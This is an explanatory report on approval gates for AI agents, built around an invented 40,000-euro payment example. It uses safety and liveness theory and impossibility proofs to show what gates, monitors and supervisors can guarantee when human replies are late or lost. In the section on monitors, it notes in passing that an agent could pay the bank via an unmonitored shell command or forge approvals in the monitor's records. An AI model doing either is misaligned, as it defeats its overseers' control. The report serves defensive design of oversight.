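# Human approval gates for AI agents when replies are delayed: what can and cannot be guaranteed

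## What an approval gate is and what it is asked to guarantee

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and calls tools to carry out tasks, such as sending e-mail, editing files, changing database records and paying invoices. An approval gate holds back such an action and executes it only when a stated rule about a human reply allows it. In OpenAI's agent toolkit, for example, a developer can mark a tool that cancels customer orders as needing approval. The run then pauses at each call to that tool until someone approves or rejects the call.

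*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around language models, lists two common patterns of human oversight besides approval gates: people inspect results after the agent has acted, or the agent runs freely until a risk signal halts it. Such a halt becomes an approval gate if the halted action then waits for a person's reply.

People want an approval gate to stop every harmful action and still let useful work get done. These goals hardly conflict while the reviewer is at the screen, but they begin to when a reply is late, lost, or never sent.

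### A payment at 18:00

In an example with invented figures, a company's accounting agent proposes at 18:00 to pay a supplier 40,000 euros. If a genuine invoice is still unpaid at midnight, the company owes a late fee of 800 euros. Two per cent of such proposals are fraudulent, with a forged invoice or a swapped account number, and paying one loses the full 40,000 euros. Reviewers answer 90% of requests by midnight.

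Of 1,000 such proposals, 980 are genuine and 20 are fraudulent. Suppose reviewers answer both kinds equally quickly. By midnight they have replied to 882 genuine proposals and 18 fraudulent ones, while 98 genuine and 2 fraudulent proposals are still waiting.

### From proposal to execution

The payment passes through the gate in six steps.

1. The agent submits a proposal, which is one specific action with its exact arguments: this sum, this account, this invoice. Single actions are the usual unit in practice too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, lists one request per command as the default in Claude Code, Cursor, Copilot CLI and several others.

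2. A rule determines whether a person has to look. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe the common order: rules that forbid come first, then rules that allow, and whatever remains goes to a human. They sort actions by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage a mistake would do. A large outgoing payment scores badly on both.

3. The request travels to the reviewer. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, it contains the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the agent's reason for the call.

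4. The reviewer approves or refuses. Some gates also accept an edited version; since an edit changes the arguments, the result is in effect a new proposal that its editor has approved.

5. The reply travels back, usually with a token that ties it to the paused action.

6. The gate executes the action or discards it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for company software, restores the saved call at this point so that the arguments cannot drift during the wait. After a refusal the agent receives the reviewer's reasons.

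The response delay is the time the request spends travelling to the reviewer, waiting to be read and being reviewed, plus the time the reply takes to travel back. A further gap between the approval's arrival and the execution can make the approval stale. Software contributes very little to the response delay. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of the approval and stop controls in six agent frameworks, presents a gate that adds about one millisecond per write, and puts human decisions at seconds to minutes. Approval of the payment can easily take longer than that. If the request reaches the reviewer's phone at 18:00, and the reviewer opens it at 21:10 and spends six minutes on the invoice, the response delay is 196 minutes, including 190 minutes when the request was unread.

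Vendors build for much longer waits. An expense-approval example in Cloudflare's documentation gives the approver seven days. OpenAI lets developers store a paused run in a database and resume it later. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that an approval workflow with no timeout and no backup reviewer leaves the agent stalled indefinitely when reviewers are away.

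### Safety and liveness

The terms for what a gate should guarantee come from the study of programs that run several processes at once. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) named a statement that something will not happen a safety property, and a statement that something must happen a liveness property. Lamport later described safety as what the program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

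Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined this precisely in *Defining Liveness*. A run is an infinite sequence of states, and a run that stops is treated as repeating its last state forever. For the payment gate, a state would record the time, the pending proposals, the replies so far and the payments made. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set.

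A property P is a safety property if every run σ that violates it goes wrong for good at some definite step. Write σᵢ for the first i states of the run and β for any continuation:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

Suppose a payment goes out at 19:04 without approval. The record up to 19:04 is enough to show this, and an approval at 19:05 does not change it.

P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α can still turn out well:

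∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P

"Every safe proposal eventually executes" is a liveness property. A reply that has not come this year may still come next year, so no wait, however long, proves a violation. Alpern and Schneider's example is guaranteed service, which requires that every request for service eventually succeeds. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç (2023) note in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that observing a finite part of a run can always expose a broken safety property but never a broken liveness property.

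This limits what someone can learn by watching the gate, but a person who reads its code may know more. If the code deletes every unanswered proposal at midnight and blocks its resubmission, that person can prove, without waiting, that some safe payments will never go out. The definition of liveness covers all conceivable continuations, including those this gate could never produce.

Safety and liveness properties are each trivial to satisfy alone. An unplugged gate never executes anything unapproved, and a gate that executes every proposal at once leaves no safe proposal waiting. A useful specification therefore needs both kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. One of their examples closely resembles an approval gate: an event of a second type eventually happens, and until then only events of a first type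 do. If the first type is "hold" and the second is "approval arrives", the safety property is that the gate does nothing but hold before an approval, and the liveness property is that an approval eventually arrives.

A programmer working alone can guarantee safety by checking that no step of the program leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Proving liveness requires what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, which in practice means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For a program that works through a list, that quantity is the number of items left. A gate waiting for a person has no such quantity unless its designer assumes something about when people reply. Khan therefore leaves liveness out of the contract for approval gates and assigns it to the approver and the framework.

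### Safe in procedure, safe in outcome, and in time

"Nothing harmful gets through" can mean two things. Procedural safety means that no gated action executes without a valid approval of that action. Outcome safety means that no unsafe action executes, whether or not someone approved it.

Procedural safety depends on what counts as execution and what counts as a valid approval. Khan counts an action as executed once the tool can no longer revoke it on its own. The payment is therefore executed roughly when the bank accepts the order, not when the proposal is submitted to the gate. In *Guarded Commits*, a design for recording approvals in agent workflows, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) observe that a log entry reading "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved. Their gate compares the recorded decision with the pending action just before execution and blocks the action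 if its content has changed since the approval, so approval to pay 40,000 euros to one account does not permit paying that amount to another.

A gate can satisfy procedural safety and still pay a forged invoice. If the forgery deceives the reviewer, the gate executes exactly what the reviewer approved, and the company loses 40,000 euros. Conversely, a genuine payment that bypasses the gate violates procedural safety but harms nobody. Formally, "no unapproved payments" and "no fraudulent payments" are both safety properties, because each is violated at a definite moment. The gate's records are enough to detect an unapproved payment, but a fraud may be discovered only weeks later, when the real supplier complains. The more often reviewers approve the wrong thing, the less procedural safety protects against fraud.

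Liveness also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading requires only that every safe proposal eventually executes, so paying the supplier next March would satisfy it. The strong reading, bounded liveness, requires every safe proposal to execute before a stated deadline, which for the company is midnight. With the invented figures, a gate that pays only on approval misses that deadline for at least the 98 genuine proposals still unanswered at midnight.

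A deadline changes the logic of the guarantee. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, points out that "something good will happen eventually" is a classical liveness property, while "something good will happen within a certain amount of time", or bounded liveness, behaves in many ways like safety. Bounded liveness is useful to people running a gate because they can test for it. If a payment is due by midnight, anyone can look at the account then and see whether it went out. This assumes that midnight arrives, which is why Henzinger defines safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time.

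### What the designer may assume about the reply

No code can make a reviewer answer, so any guarantee of liveness depends on an assumption about replies. The standard options for that assumption come from *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988), a paper on how computers reach agreement over unreliable networks. The paper defines them for delays in messages between machines. This report applies the same definitions to the whole response delay, most of which is time before the reviewer has looked at the request.

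The easiest assumption to work with is a known bound, meaning that every reply arrives within a time Δ that the designer knows in advance. A supermarket self-checkout comes close. When a customer scans a bottle of wine, a light flashes and an attendant who never leaves the floor comes within two minutes.

Partial synchrony is weaker and has two versions. In the first, a bound exists but nobody knows it. A new reviewer might answer every message within some fixed time, which could be a day or a week. In the second, the bound is known but holds only after some unknown moment. For example, once a reviewer's delayed flight lands, they will answer each new message within ten minutes, but nobody knows when it will land. Requests sent before that moment may be lost in this second version, so a gate that relies on it has to resend them.

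Eventual reply means that every request gets an answer after some finite time, but delays may grow without limit within a run. This is a weaker guarantee than an unknown bound, where each run has a single Δ that covers all its requests.

Finally, the designer may have no guarantee of a reply at all. A common example is an e-mail to someone who left the company last month.

A timeout, such as seven days in an expense workflow, sets when the system stops waiting. It doesn't limit how long approvers take to answer, so it is none of these. Dwork and colleagues reject picking a figure and treating anyone slower as faulty, because too low a figure would soon make every participant faulty. The 90% in the payment case is a frequency, not a bound. It rules out a known bound of six hours, but it doesn't show whether the other 10% of replies come in the morning or never.

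Safety depends on these assumptions much less than liveness does, and Dwork and colleagues give a short argument for this. Suppose a gate is safe in every run in which replies become prompt from some moment on. If it failed in a run in which they never do, the failure would occur at some finite step. Another run could be identical through that step but have prompt replies afterward. That run would meet the assumption and still contain the failure, which is a contradiction. The paper's Dijkstra Prize citation, from the distributed computing conference DISC (2007), credited it with helping people see that a system can stay safe at all times and make its progress during stable periods.

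The argument fails when the maximum reply delay is known, because a designer can build that limit into the gate. Suppose a gate pays 40,000 euros at midnight unless someone has objected, and the reviewer recognises every fraud. If objections always arrive within six hours and the gate allows at least that long, no forger gets any money. If an objection arrives at five past midnight, the money has already been paid.

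## What can be guaranteed when the reply may be late or never come

In the payment example, 98 genuine and 2 fraudulent proposals are still unanswered at midnight. If the reviewer's reply is the gate's only evidence about an invoice, no rule can guarantee both that genuine invoices are paid on time and that forgers are not paid. The proof compares two possible evenings.

### Two silent evenings

On each of two evenings, an agent proposes at 18:00 to pay 40,000 euros to the same account. The gate sends the request for approval, and no reply comes before midnight. The only difference is that the account belongs to the supplier on the first evening and to a forger on the second.

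On both evenings, the gate has the same proposal and clock readings and has received no reply by midnight. A deterministic gate, meaning one whose program and record so far fix its next step, must therefore do the same thing on both. If it pays by midnight, it pays the forger on the second evening, which breaks outcome safety. If it does not pay by then, the supplier goes unpaid on the first evening, which breaks bounded liveness.

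In symbols, let s be the safe run, u the unsafe run, D the deadline and h(r, t) the gate's record in run r at time t. The gate's step at time t is some function f of that record. Then:

h(s, t) = h(u, t) for all t ≤ D ⇒ f(h(s, t)) = f(h(u, t)) for all t ≤ D

Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) defines knowledge using the same idea. A processor knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the processor cannot distinguish from the present one. By this definition, even when the payment is safe, the gate never knows that before midnight.

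Reminders don't help, because they can also go unanswered on both evenings. A more sophisticated program inside the gate doesn't help either, unless it receives additional information.

A gate that must also satisfy procedural safety fails on the first evening. Paying without approval violates procedural safety even though the invoice is genuine, and holding the payment misses the deadline.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) gives a more general condition. It defines a monitor as anything that returns a verdict on a proposed action, such as a language model, a rule engine or a human. One list contains the sets of monitors that may together approve a bad action, and a second contains the sets that may together reject a good action or never answer. A rule that is both safe and live exists only if no set from the first list, combined with a set from the second, includes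 every monitor. A single reviewer who never errs but may stay silent fails this test, because that reviewer is the whole panel and is in a set on the second list. Larger panels can pass, depending on which monitors may fail together.

### Tossing a coin

Suppose the gate decides at random on a silent evening, perhaps by tossing one coin at midnight or one every minute, and let r be the total probability that it pays by the deadline. The coin tosses don't depend on who owns the account, so r is the same on both evenings. The gate therefore pays a forger with probability r and misses a genuine payment with probability 1 − r, and these two error probabilities always add up to 1.

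*An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) states the underlying principle as a lemma that a process makes a given decision with the same probability in runs it cannot tell apart. For the 100 unanswered proposals, r = 0.5 results in an average of 49 late payments and one payment to a forger. Lowering r to 0.1 changes these averages to about 88 late payments and 0.2 payments to forgers.

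These error rates cover only the evenings when the reviewer hasn't replied by midnight. If the reviewer is always right but misses that deadline for one proposal in ten, whether genuine or not, the error rates over all proposals are 0.1(1 − r) and 0.1r, which sum to 10%. If 99% of replies came in time, the sum would fall to 1%. Faster replies therefore reduce the total error, while changing r only shifts it between late payments and paid frauds.

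Evidence from other sources also reduces it. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a control layer for agent actions in which a human decision, a timeout, or new policy or state signals can resolve a held action. An approval changes the recorded state, and the system then evaluates the action again under the same rule rather than releasing it directly. A confirmation of the account number from the supplier's own portal could count as such a signal, and it would distinguish the two evenings.

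Most such evidence is imperfect. Suppose an automatic check flags 80% of forged invoices and 5% of genuine ones, and the gate pays every unflagged proposal at midnight. Among silent evenings it then misses 5% of genuine payments and pays 20% of forgers. The two rates add up to 25%, and for the 100 unanswered proposals the gate makes on average 4.9 late payments and pays 0.4 forgers. In general, let P and Q be the probability distributions of the gate's record on silent evenings with a safe and an unsafe proposal. Whatever rule the gate follows:

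P(safe proposal not executed) + P(unsafe proposal executed) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For the automatic check it is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the two error rates of any rule based on its flag must add up to at least 25%. Identical records have a distance of 0, so the two rates must add up to at least 100%, as with the coin. Both errors can be zero only at a distance of 1, where the evidence separates safe from unsafe proposals perfectly and the gate does not need a reviewer.

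### Waiting without a deadline

The problem is much easier without the midnight deadline. If the reviewer approves every safe proposal and refuses every unsafe one, and every request eventually gets a reply, the gate can wait for the reply, then execute the proposal if it is approved and discard it if it is refused.

This gate is safe because it acts only on approvals, and a correct reviewer approves only safe actions. It is live because a safe proposal eventually gets a reply, the reply is an approval, and the gate then executes the action. The designer does not need to know a bound on the delay, and the gate does not need a clock. The falling quantity that a liveness proof requires is the time left until the reply, which is finite even though nobody knows its length at the start.

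The two silent evenings are no longer a problem because the gate doesn't have to act while they look the same. It can wait for the reply, which eventually arrives as an approval on one evening and a refusal on the other.

The proof also assumes that the software reliably completes its own steps. In *LoopSkill* (2026), a study of a strict control protocol for coding agents, the language model had to produce exact field names, choose among several content fingerprints, register task identifiers and file its reports under prescribed paths. Each check was reasonable by itself, but no run reached final sign-off, which the paper attributes to the low probability of passing all the checks in succession. If a process has 20 steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, only 12% of attempts get through. A gate that loses approvals at that rate is not live, even if its reviewer is diligent.

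If replies can be lost forever, no gate can guarantee both that it will eventually pay every genuine invoice and that it will never pay a forged one, even if it can wait indefinitely. Suppose one invoice is genuine and another is forged, and no reply ever arrives about either. A live gate, meaning one that eventually pays every genuine invoice, must pay the genuine one at some finite time T. The record of the forged case is identical up to T, so the gate pays the forged invoice too.

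Resending the request helps when each attempt has some chance of success. If each request independently gets an answer with probability p, the probability of no answer after n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, ten requests leave about a 0.1% chance of no answer. For any fixed p above 0, resending indefinitely eventually gets a reply with probability 1, but the reply has no guaranteed deadline. If the approver has left the company, p is 0 and resending doesn't help.

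The same dependence arises when software derives a robot's controller from a specification. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) states that whether a suitable controller exists "depends critically on liveness (justice) assumptions" about the robot's environment and its goals. For an approval gate, the reviewer is part of the environment. The guarantee "if every request gets a reply, every safe proposal executes" is true of the waiting gate even in a company where nobody ever replies. To learn whether payments will go out, one has to check whether every request gets a reply.

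### What each timing assumption allows

If the response delay has a known bound Δ, an answer by the deadline can again be guaranteed, provided the request is sent at least Δ beforehand. With a bound of six hours and a midnight deadline, a request sent at 18:00 will be answered in time, but one sent at 19:00 may not be answered until 01:00. The two silent evenings cannot both occur under this assumption, because a request sent early enough is always answered by the deadline.

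Partial synchrony gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the reviewer on the delayed flight answers each new message within ten minutes (Δ) once the plane lands, and the gate resends its request every 15 minutes. If the plane lands at 22:40, the next request goes out by 22:55 and the reply arrives by 23:05. The latest the reply can arrive is the landing time plus the resending interval plus Δ, so if the plane lands at 23:50, the reply may not arrive until 00:15. Since the designer does not know the landing time, the gate cannot guarantee a reply by midnight.

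The table assumes a correct reviewer, software that keeps running, and no evidence besides the reply. "Yes" means the waiting gate provides the guarantee, with resending where needed. "No" means no gate can provide it without giving up outcome safety.

| Assumption about replies | No unsafe action executes | Every safe proposal executes eventually | Every safe proposal executes by a stated deadline |
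|---|---|---|---|
| Every reply arrives within a known time Δ | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the request goes out at least Δ before the deadline |
| Every reply arrives within some fixed but unknown time | Yes | Yes | No |
| A known Δ holds from some unknown moment on | Yes | Yes, with resending | No |
| Every request gets a reply after some finite time | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90% of replies arrive by the deadline, and the rest may never come | Yes | No | No, though 90% do on average |
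| No guarantee of any reply | Yes | No | No |

The second column never changes because the waiting gate does nothing without an approval.

### Did the approval arrive in time?

A reviewer who replies may still not know whether the reply counted. Suppose the reviewer approves the payment at 23:55 over a network that can lose messages, and the gate discards unanswered proposals at midnight. The reviewer also keeps the books and wants to mark the invoice as settled by midnight if and only if the gate pays.

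The gate can check whether it has received an approval, but the reviewer has to rely on a confirmation, which can also get lost. If the confirmation is lost, the gate has paid the invoice and the reviewer doesn't know. If the gate instead waited to pay until the reviewer acknowledged the confirmation, the acknowledgement could get lost, and the reviewer would have marked an unpaid invoice as settled.

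This is the two-generals problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. In Halpern and Moses's version, two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. If a plan guarantees that neither division attacks alone, then neither will ever attack under that plan, even when every message arrives.

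The proof, applied to the payment, is based on the number of messages that arrive. Suppose some exchange of messages guarantees that the gate's payment and the reviewer's entry match by midnight. Among all the evenings on which the gate pays, take one with the fewest delivered messages.

1. Whoever sent the last delivered message acts without knowing whether it arrived.

2. Now imagine that this message got lost, along with any sent after it. The sender's record is unchanged, so the sender still acts.

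3. Because the two actions always match, the recipient must act as well. This is an evening with a payment and one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the evening with the fewest.

The only remaining possibility is an evening when no message arrives, but then the gate pays without an approval, so no such exchange exists.

The company can avoid this problem by accepting a weaker guarantee. If the reviewer may update the books the next morning, the gate can release the payment when it receives approval, and the reviewer can check the gate's record then. The gate no longer has to wait for an acknowledgement, but the guarantee depends on the reviewer eventually reaching that record.

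Another way around the problem is to use a reliable network. Halpern and Moses consider a message that arrives either immediately or after a delay ε. If the message doesn't include its sending time, each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε. Common knowledge requires every such level at once, so the two parties never reach it. If they share a clock and the message includes its sending time, the fact that it was sent becomes common knowledge ε after that time.

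For the payment, suppose the network delivers every message within five minutes. An approval sent by 23:55 then arrives by midnight, and both sides know it, so the reviewer can treat 23:55 as the cut-off and needs no confirmation for approvals sent before then. Only the network's delay has to be bounded, and the reviewer may still take until next week to decide. Companies can buy such a network more easily than they can find a reviewer who never misses a message.

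Randomness also helps here, unlike on the silent evenings. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum study an algorithm by Varghese and Lynch in which two or more parties exchange messages for R rounds. One party secretly draws a random number k between 1 and R and includes it in its messages. Each party counts how many levels of "I know that the others know" it has reached, and acts if it has received k and its count is at least k. The counts differ by at most one, so the parties can disagree only if k equals the higher count, which has probability at most 1/R. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can do better if message losses do not depend on the random draws.

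Adding rounds lowers the risk of a mismatch but makes the payment depend on more messages getting through. With 100 rounds, the risk is at most 1%. But if the network fails after ten rounds, the counts are at about ten, and the gate releases the payment only about one time in ten, even though the reviewer approved it.

### Several copies of one gate

A gate that runs on a single computer stops executing anything when that computer fails. To avoid this, a company might run the gate on several computers, but the copies can disagree. If an approval arrives at 23:59 and reaches only copy A, A is ready to pay while copy B discards the proposal at midnight.

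Zanolini distinguishes two cases. In the first, the check is factual, such as whether an account number matches the order, and all correct monitors eventually return the same verdict. Separate gates can then reach the same decision without consulting each other. In the second, correct monitors may differ, so the gates have to agree on a single outcome. Copies of a gate that apply a midnight cut-off to a late approval also have to agree, because they may reach different decisions even if each follows its rules correctly.

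The best-known impossibility result in distributed computing concerns this kind of agreement. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) consider two or more processes that each start with a 0 or a 1. All those that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes. The network delivers every message exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The processes have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use timeouts, and one of them may stop without warning. Under these conditions, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that any process ever decides.

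The proof follows the states in which both outcomes are still possible, here called open states. It has two steps.

1. Some starting state is open. Suppose instead that the starting values always settled the outcome. One could then change the values one process at a time until the outcome switched, and find two neighbouring starting states with different outcomes that differ only in the value of a single process. If that process stays silent, the others cannot tell the two states apart and must decide the same in both. They cannot wait for it either, because it may have stopped for good.

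2. From any open state, a suitable order of deliveries lets the oldest waiting message arrive and still leaves the state open. Otherwise there would be some critical point at which the order of two events fixed the outcome. If the events concern different processes, the order makes no difference to the resulting state. If they concern the same process, that process could pause while the others decide without it. Its delayed steps would still be able to lead to either outcome, which contradicts the decision already made.

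Repeating the second step forever produces a run in which every message arrives but no process ever decides. This can happen without any process failing. Because a process might fail, the others cannot wait for it.

The limits of a single approval gate do not depend on this result, which Bushkov and Guerraoui's *Safety-Liveness Exclusion in Distributed Computing* interprets as a trade-off between safety and liveness. A single gate has no second gate to agree with, and if the reviewer's answer always arrives, however late, the gate can wait for it. But the problem of the two silent evenings remains even if the gate has a perfect clock and its computer never fails.

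The two results also differ in whether randomness helps. Michael's lecture slides, *Randomized Consensus*, point out that the 1985 theorem assumes deterministic processes and that Ben-Or's randomised algorithm gets around it. Random choices can help several copies agree on one outcome, but they contain no information about who owns the supplier's account.

Replicated gates can also use the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, which keep all decisions consistent whatever the delays and reach a decision once delays settle. For copies that may crash but never lie, the protocol needs at least 2t + 1 copies to tolerate t crashes. With three copies and one possible crash it works like this:

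1. The copies take turns as leader. Each copy tells the current leader which outcomes it can accept.

2. The leader proposes an outcome that at least two copies accept, possibly including itself.

3. Copies that receive the proposal lock that outcome, which means that they stop accepting any other, and send an acknowledgement.

4. The leader decides once it has two acknowledgements. If it fails to get them, the next copy takes over. Between turns the copies compare locks, and a copy gives up its lock if it learns of a different one that is at least as recent.

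Suppose a leader has decided to pay. Two of the three copies have then locked "pay". A later leader needs two copies to accept "discard" but can find at most one, so those locks stay in place. This holds however long messages take, so slow messages can delay a decision but cannot produce two conflicting ones.

Once messages between working copies arrive in the same round they are sent, all of those copies decide within 4(N + 1) further rounds, where N is the number of copies (16 rounds for three copies). If a bound on the delay exists but is unknown, each round lasts a little longer than the one before, until rounds are long enough for messages to arrive in time.

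Two copies cannot tolerate one crash under partial synchrony. The proof is similar to the one with the two silent evenings. If both copies start with "discard" and B has crashed, A must eventually discard on its own. If both start with "pay" and A has crashed, B must eventually pay. Now suppose both are running, A starts with "discard", B starts with "pay", and the messages between them are so slow that none arrives before both decide. Each copy has the same record it would have if the other had crashed, so A discards and B pays.

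Agreement among the copies does not guarantee that the payment goes out. If one of three copies holds the approval and the other two do not, the protocol may settle on either outcome. If all three start with "discard", they will agree to discard. If the reviewer has not replied, the copies can quickly agree that they are still waiting, but this does not make the reply arrive any sooner.

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) claims liveness for an agent system without supplying a mechanism of this kind. Software agents in this architecture must agree among themselves before they commit to compatible actions. The safety property, that no two agents commit to incompatible actions, needs no assumption about timing. The liveness property, called ConditionalLiveness in the specification, is that eventually every agent has either committed or failed. It assumes partial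 synchrony and a limit on the number of compromised agents, and Goujon labels it a reasoned heuristic, not a proved property.

The architecture has no failure detector, no adaptive timeout, no procedure for replacing a stalled leader and no source of randomness. Goujon acknowledges this and leaves open how termination could be "established rather than postulated". One known way is to change leaders and lengthen rounds, as Dwork and colleagues do. Their version for participants that may lie needs at least 3t + 1 participants to tolerate t liars, which is the same limit that Goujon adopts.

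Adding such a mechanism would still allow a proof of termination only for networks whose delays settle, and Goujon accepts that a real network's delays may not. When the missing message is a person's approval, a better protocol between computers cannot make the delay settle. A company would need someone on duty who is required to answer within a stated time, and that person could still fail to do so.

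## What a gate can enforce, and how delay weakens a stop command

Research in computer security has worked out which rules a program can enforce by watching and blocking the actions of another program.

### Monitors that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that run beside a program and check each step just before it happens. If a step would break a rule, the monitor shuts the program down, which is the only action it can take. Firewalls work this way.

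Schneider shows that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. The monitor observes one run, so whether that run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The program may stop at any moment, so the monitor must cut off a run that currently breaks the rule, even if a later step would have made it comply. It must also do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these three conditions is a safety property.

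The rule "no payment without an approval" meets these conditions. The monitor keeps a list of approvals and shuts the agent down when it is about to pay without one. The rule "every approved payment goes out" does not meet them. In one of Schneider's examples, a customer has paid for a service, and a monitor can stop the provider from doing anything except delivering it, but the provider can still do nothing.

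Even the safety guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the monitor must cover every route to the action. If the agent can pay through a payment tool and also through a shell command that contacts the bank, monitoring only the tool does not prevent unapproved payments. Second, the agent must be unable to alter the monitor's records, or it could add its own approvals.

### Holding an action back and releasing it

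An approval gate can halt the agent, but it can also hold a payment and send it later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models this ability with edit automata, which are monitors that can suppress an action the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf.

Suppose a refund consists of two transfers and a ledger entry, and the company wants either all three or none. After the first transfer alone, the run breaks this rule, although the next two steps would repair it. A monitor that can only halt would have to forbid the first transfer, which would block every refund. An edit automaton can withhold the transfers until the agent submits the ledger entry and then release all three.

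Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any "renewal property", provided that an algorithm can check finite runs and that a run with no actions complies. For a renewal property P, every infinite run σ satisfies:

σ ∈ P ⇔ infinitely many finite beginnings of σ are in P

An endless series of refunds has this form because the run complies each time a refund is complete. Renewal properties include all safety properties and some liveness properties.

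An edit automaton cannot enforce "every request gets an answer" if requests can overlap. Suppose the run is request 1, request 2, answer 1, request 3, answer 2, request 4, answer 3, and so on forever. Every request gets an answer, but after the first request at least one is always open. An automaton that held everything back until no request was open would therefore wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues show the same pattern with resources that a program opens and closes.

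If an approval must be signed with the reviewer's own key, the gate cannot insert a missing one, because a monitor cannot insert an action that needs a secret key it does not have. If the gate had the key, it could always produce an approval, but that approval would no longer show that a person had agreed.

Some actions are also hard to hold back. If the agent needs a reply to an e-mail, the monitor cannot withhold the e-mail and let the agent carry on as if it had been sent. Time-dependent actions are hard to hold back too, because their effect may change if the monitor releases them later.

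### Events the gate can only watch

Deadlines behave like safety properties, but Schneider points out that a monitor cannot enforce a limit in seconds on how long someone waits, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. If the limit is a number of program steps, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds that number.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, build this difference into the definition of enforcement. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and observable ones, which it can only record. A clock tick is only observable. For a monitor to enforce a rule, every run that breaks it must have a finite beginning that

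- ends with a controllable event, and
- no continuation can repair.

The monitor must have had a chance to block the step that made the violation final. Basin and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient if the run with no events complies and an algorithm can recognise the finite runs that can still comply.

One of their examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can block logins. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of every request, which a monitor cannot enforce. Their proof carries over to a rule that the reviewer must answer within an hour, with a clock that ticks once a minute:

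1. The gate sends a request at 18:00, and the clock ticks 60 times without a reply. The run still complies, because the reply could arrive before the next tick.

2. The clock ticks again. The run now breaks the rule, and the gate could not have blocked the tick.

A working gate that can insert actions can, however, meet a deadline for its own message. Suppose the agent must receive some answer within an hour, even if it is only "no decision yet". The gate can send this message itself at 19:00. It can therefore guarantee an answer on time, but not a decision by the reviewer.

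### A supervisor with late information

The monitors described so far detect every event as soon as it happens. Control engineers have also studied what happens when information arrives late. They use a theory called supervisory control of discrete-event systems, which Ramadge and Wonham developed in the early 1980s. It describes a system, such as a factory line, as a sequence of events. A program called the supervisor can disable some of these events but not others, such as a breakdown.

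The supervisor must prevent forbidden sequences while keeping the controlled system nonblocking, which means that from every state the system can reach, some path still leads to a completed task. This is weaker than liveness, because the system doesn't have to take that path. A gate that waits for an employee who has left is nonblocking in any model that includes the event "reply arrives", even if no reply ever comes.

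Balemi, Park and Cho, and Feng Lin, among others, extended this theory to delayed messages. *Overview of Networked Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviews conditions under which a suitable supervisor exists. A small automaton for one invoice shows how delay matters. A colleague has checked the supplier's account number, but someone may change it before the agent pays.

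| State | Pay | Change the account number | Return the invoice to a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | Allowed, leads to Done | Leads to Changed | Leads to Done |
| Changed | Forbidden | Cannot happen again | Leads to Done |
| Done | Cannot happen | Cannot happen | Cannot happen |

The supervisor can disable "pay" and "return", but it cannot prevent "change". If it observes a change immediately, it disables "pay" in the state Changed and leaves "return" available. The agent then never pays an unchecked account, and every invoice can still reach Done. If the supervisor disabled "return" as well, an invoice in Changed would be stuck.

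Now suppose that news of the change may arrive late. Zhu and colleagues give a condition for several supervisors working together, which reads as follows for one. Let K be the set of permitted sequences, s a history and σ a controllable action, and let u and u′ be any series of events that the supervisor cannot prevent. Whenever the system can produce suσ, the condition requires:

suσ ∉ K ⇒ s′u′σ ∉ K for every u′ and every s′ that looks the same as s to the supervisor

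For the invoice, let s be the empty history, u the event "change" and σ the event "pay". The rule forbids paying after a change. Because u′ may be empty, the condition would require the rule to forbid paying without a change too. But the rule allows that payment, so the condition fails. No supervisor can allow payment in Checked and always block it in Changed, because its record is identical in both cases until the news arrives, as on the two silent evenings.

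The supervisor can still be safe by always disabling "pay", but then every invoice goes back to a colleague, including those the agent could have paid.

A known limit on the delay helps if the system leaves enough time to react. Suppose a new account number takes effect three minutes after someone enters it, and payments go to the old account until then. If news of the change always reaches the supervisor within two minutes, the supervisor can disable "pay" before the new number takes effect. If the news can take four minutes, a payment may go to the unchecked account.

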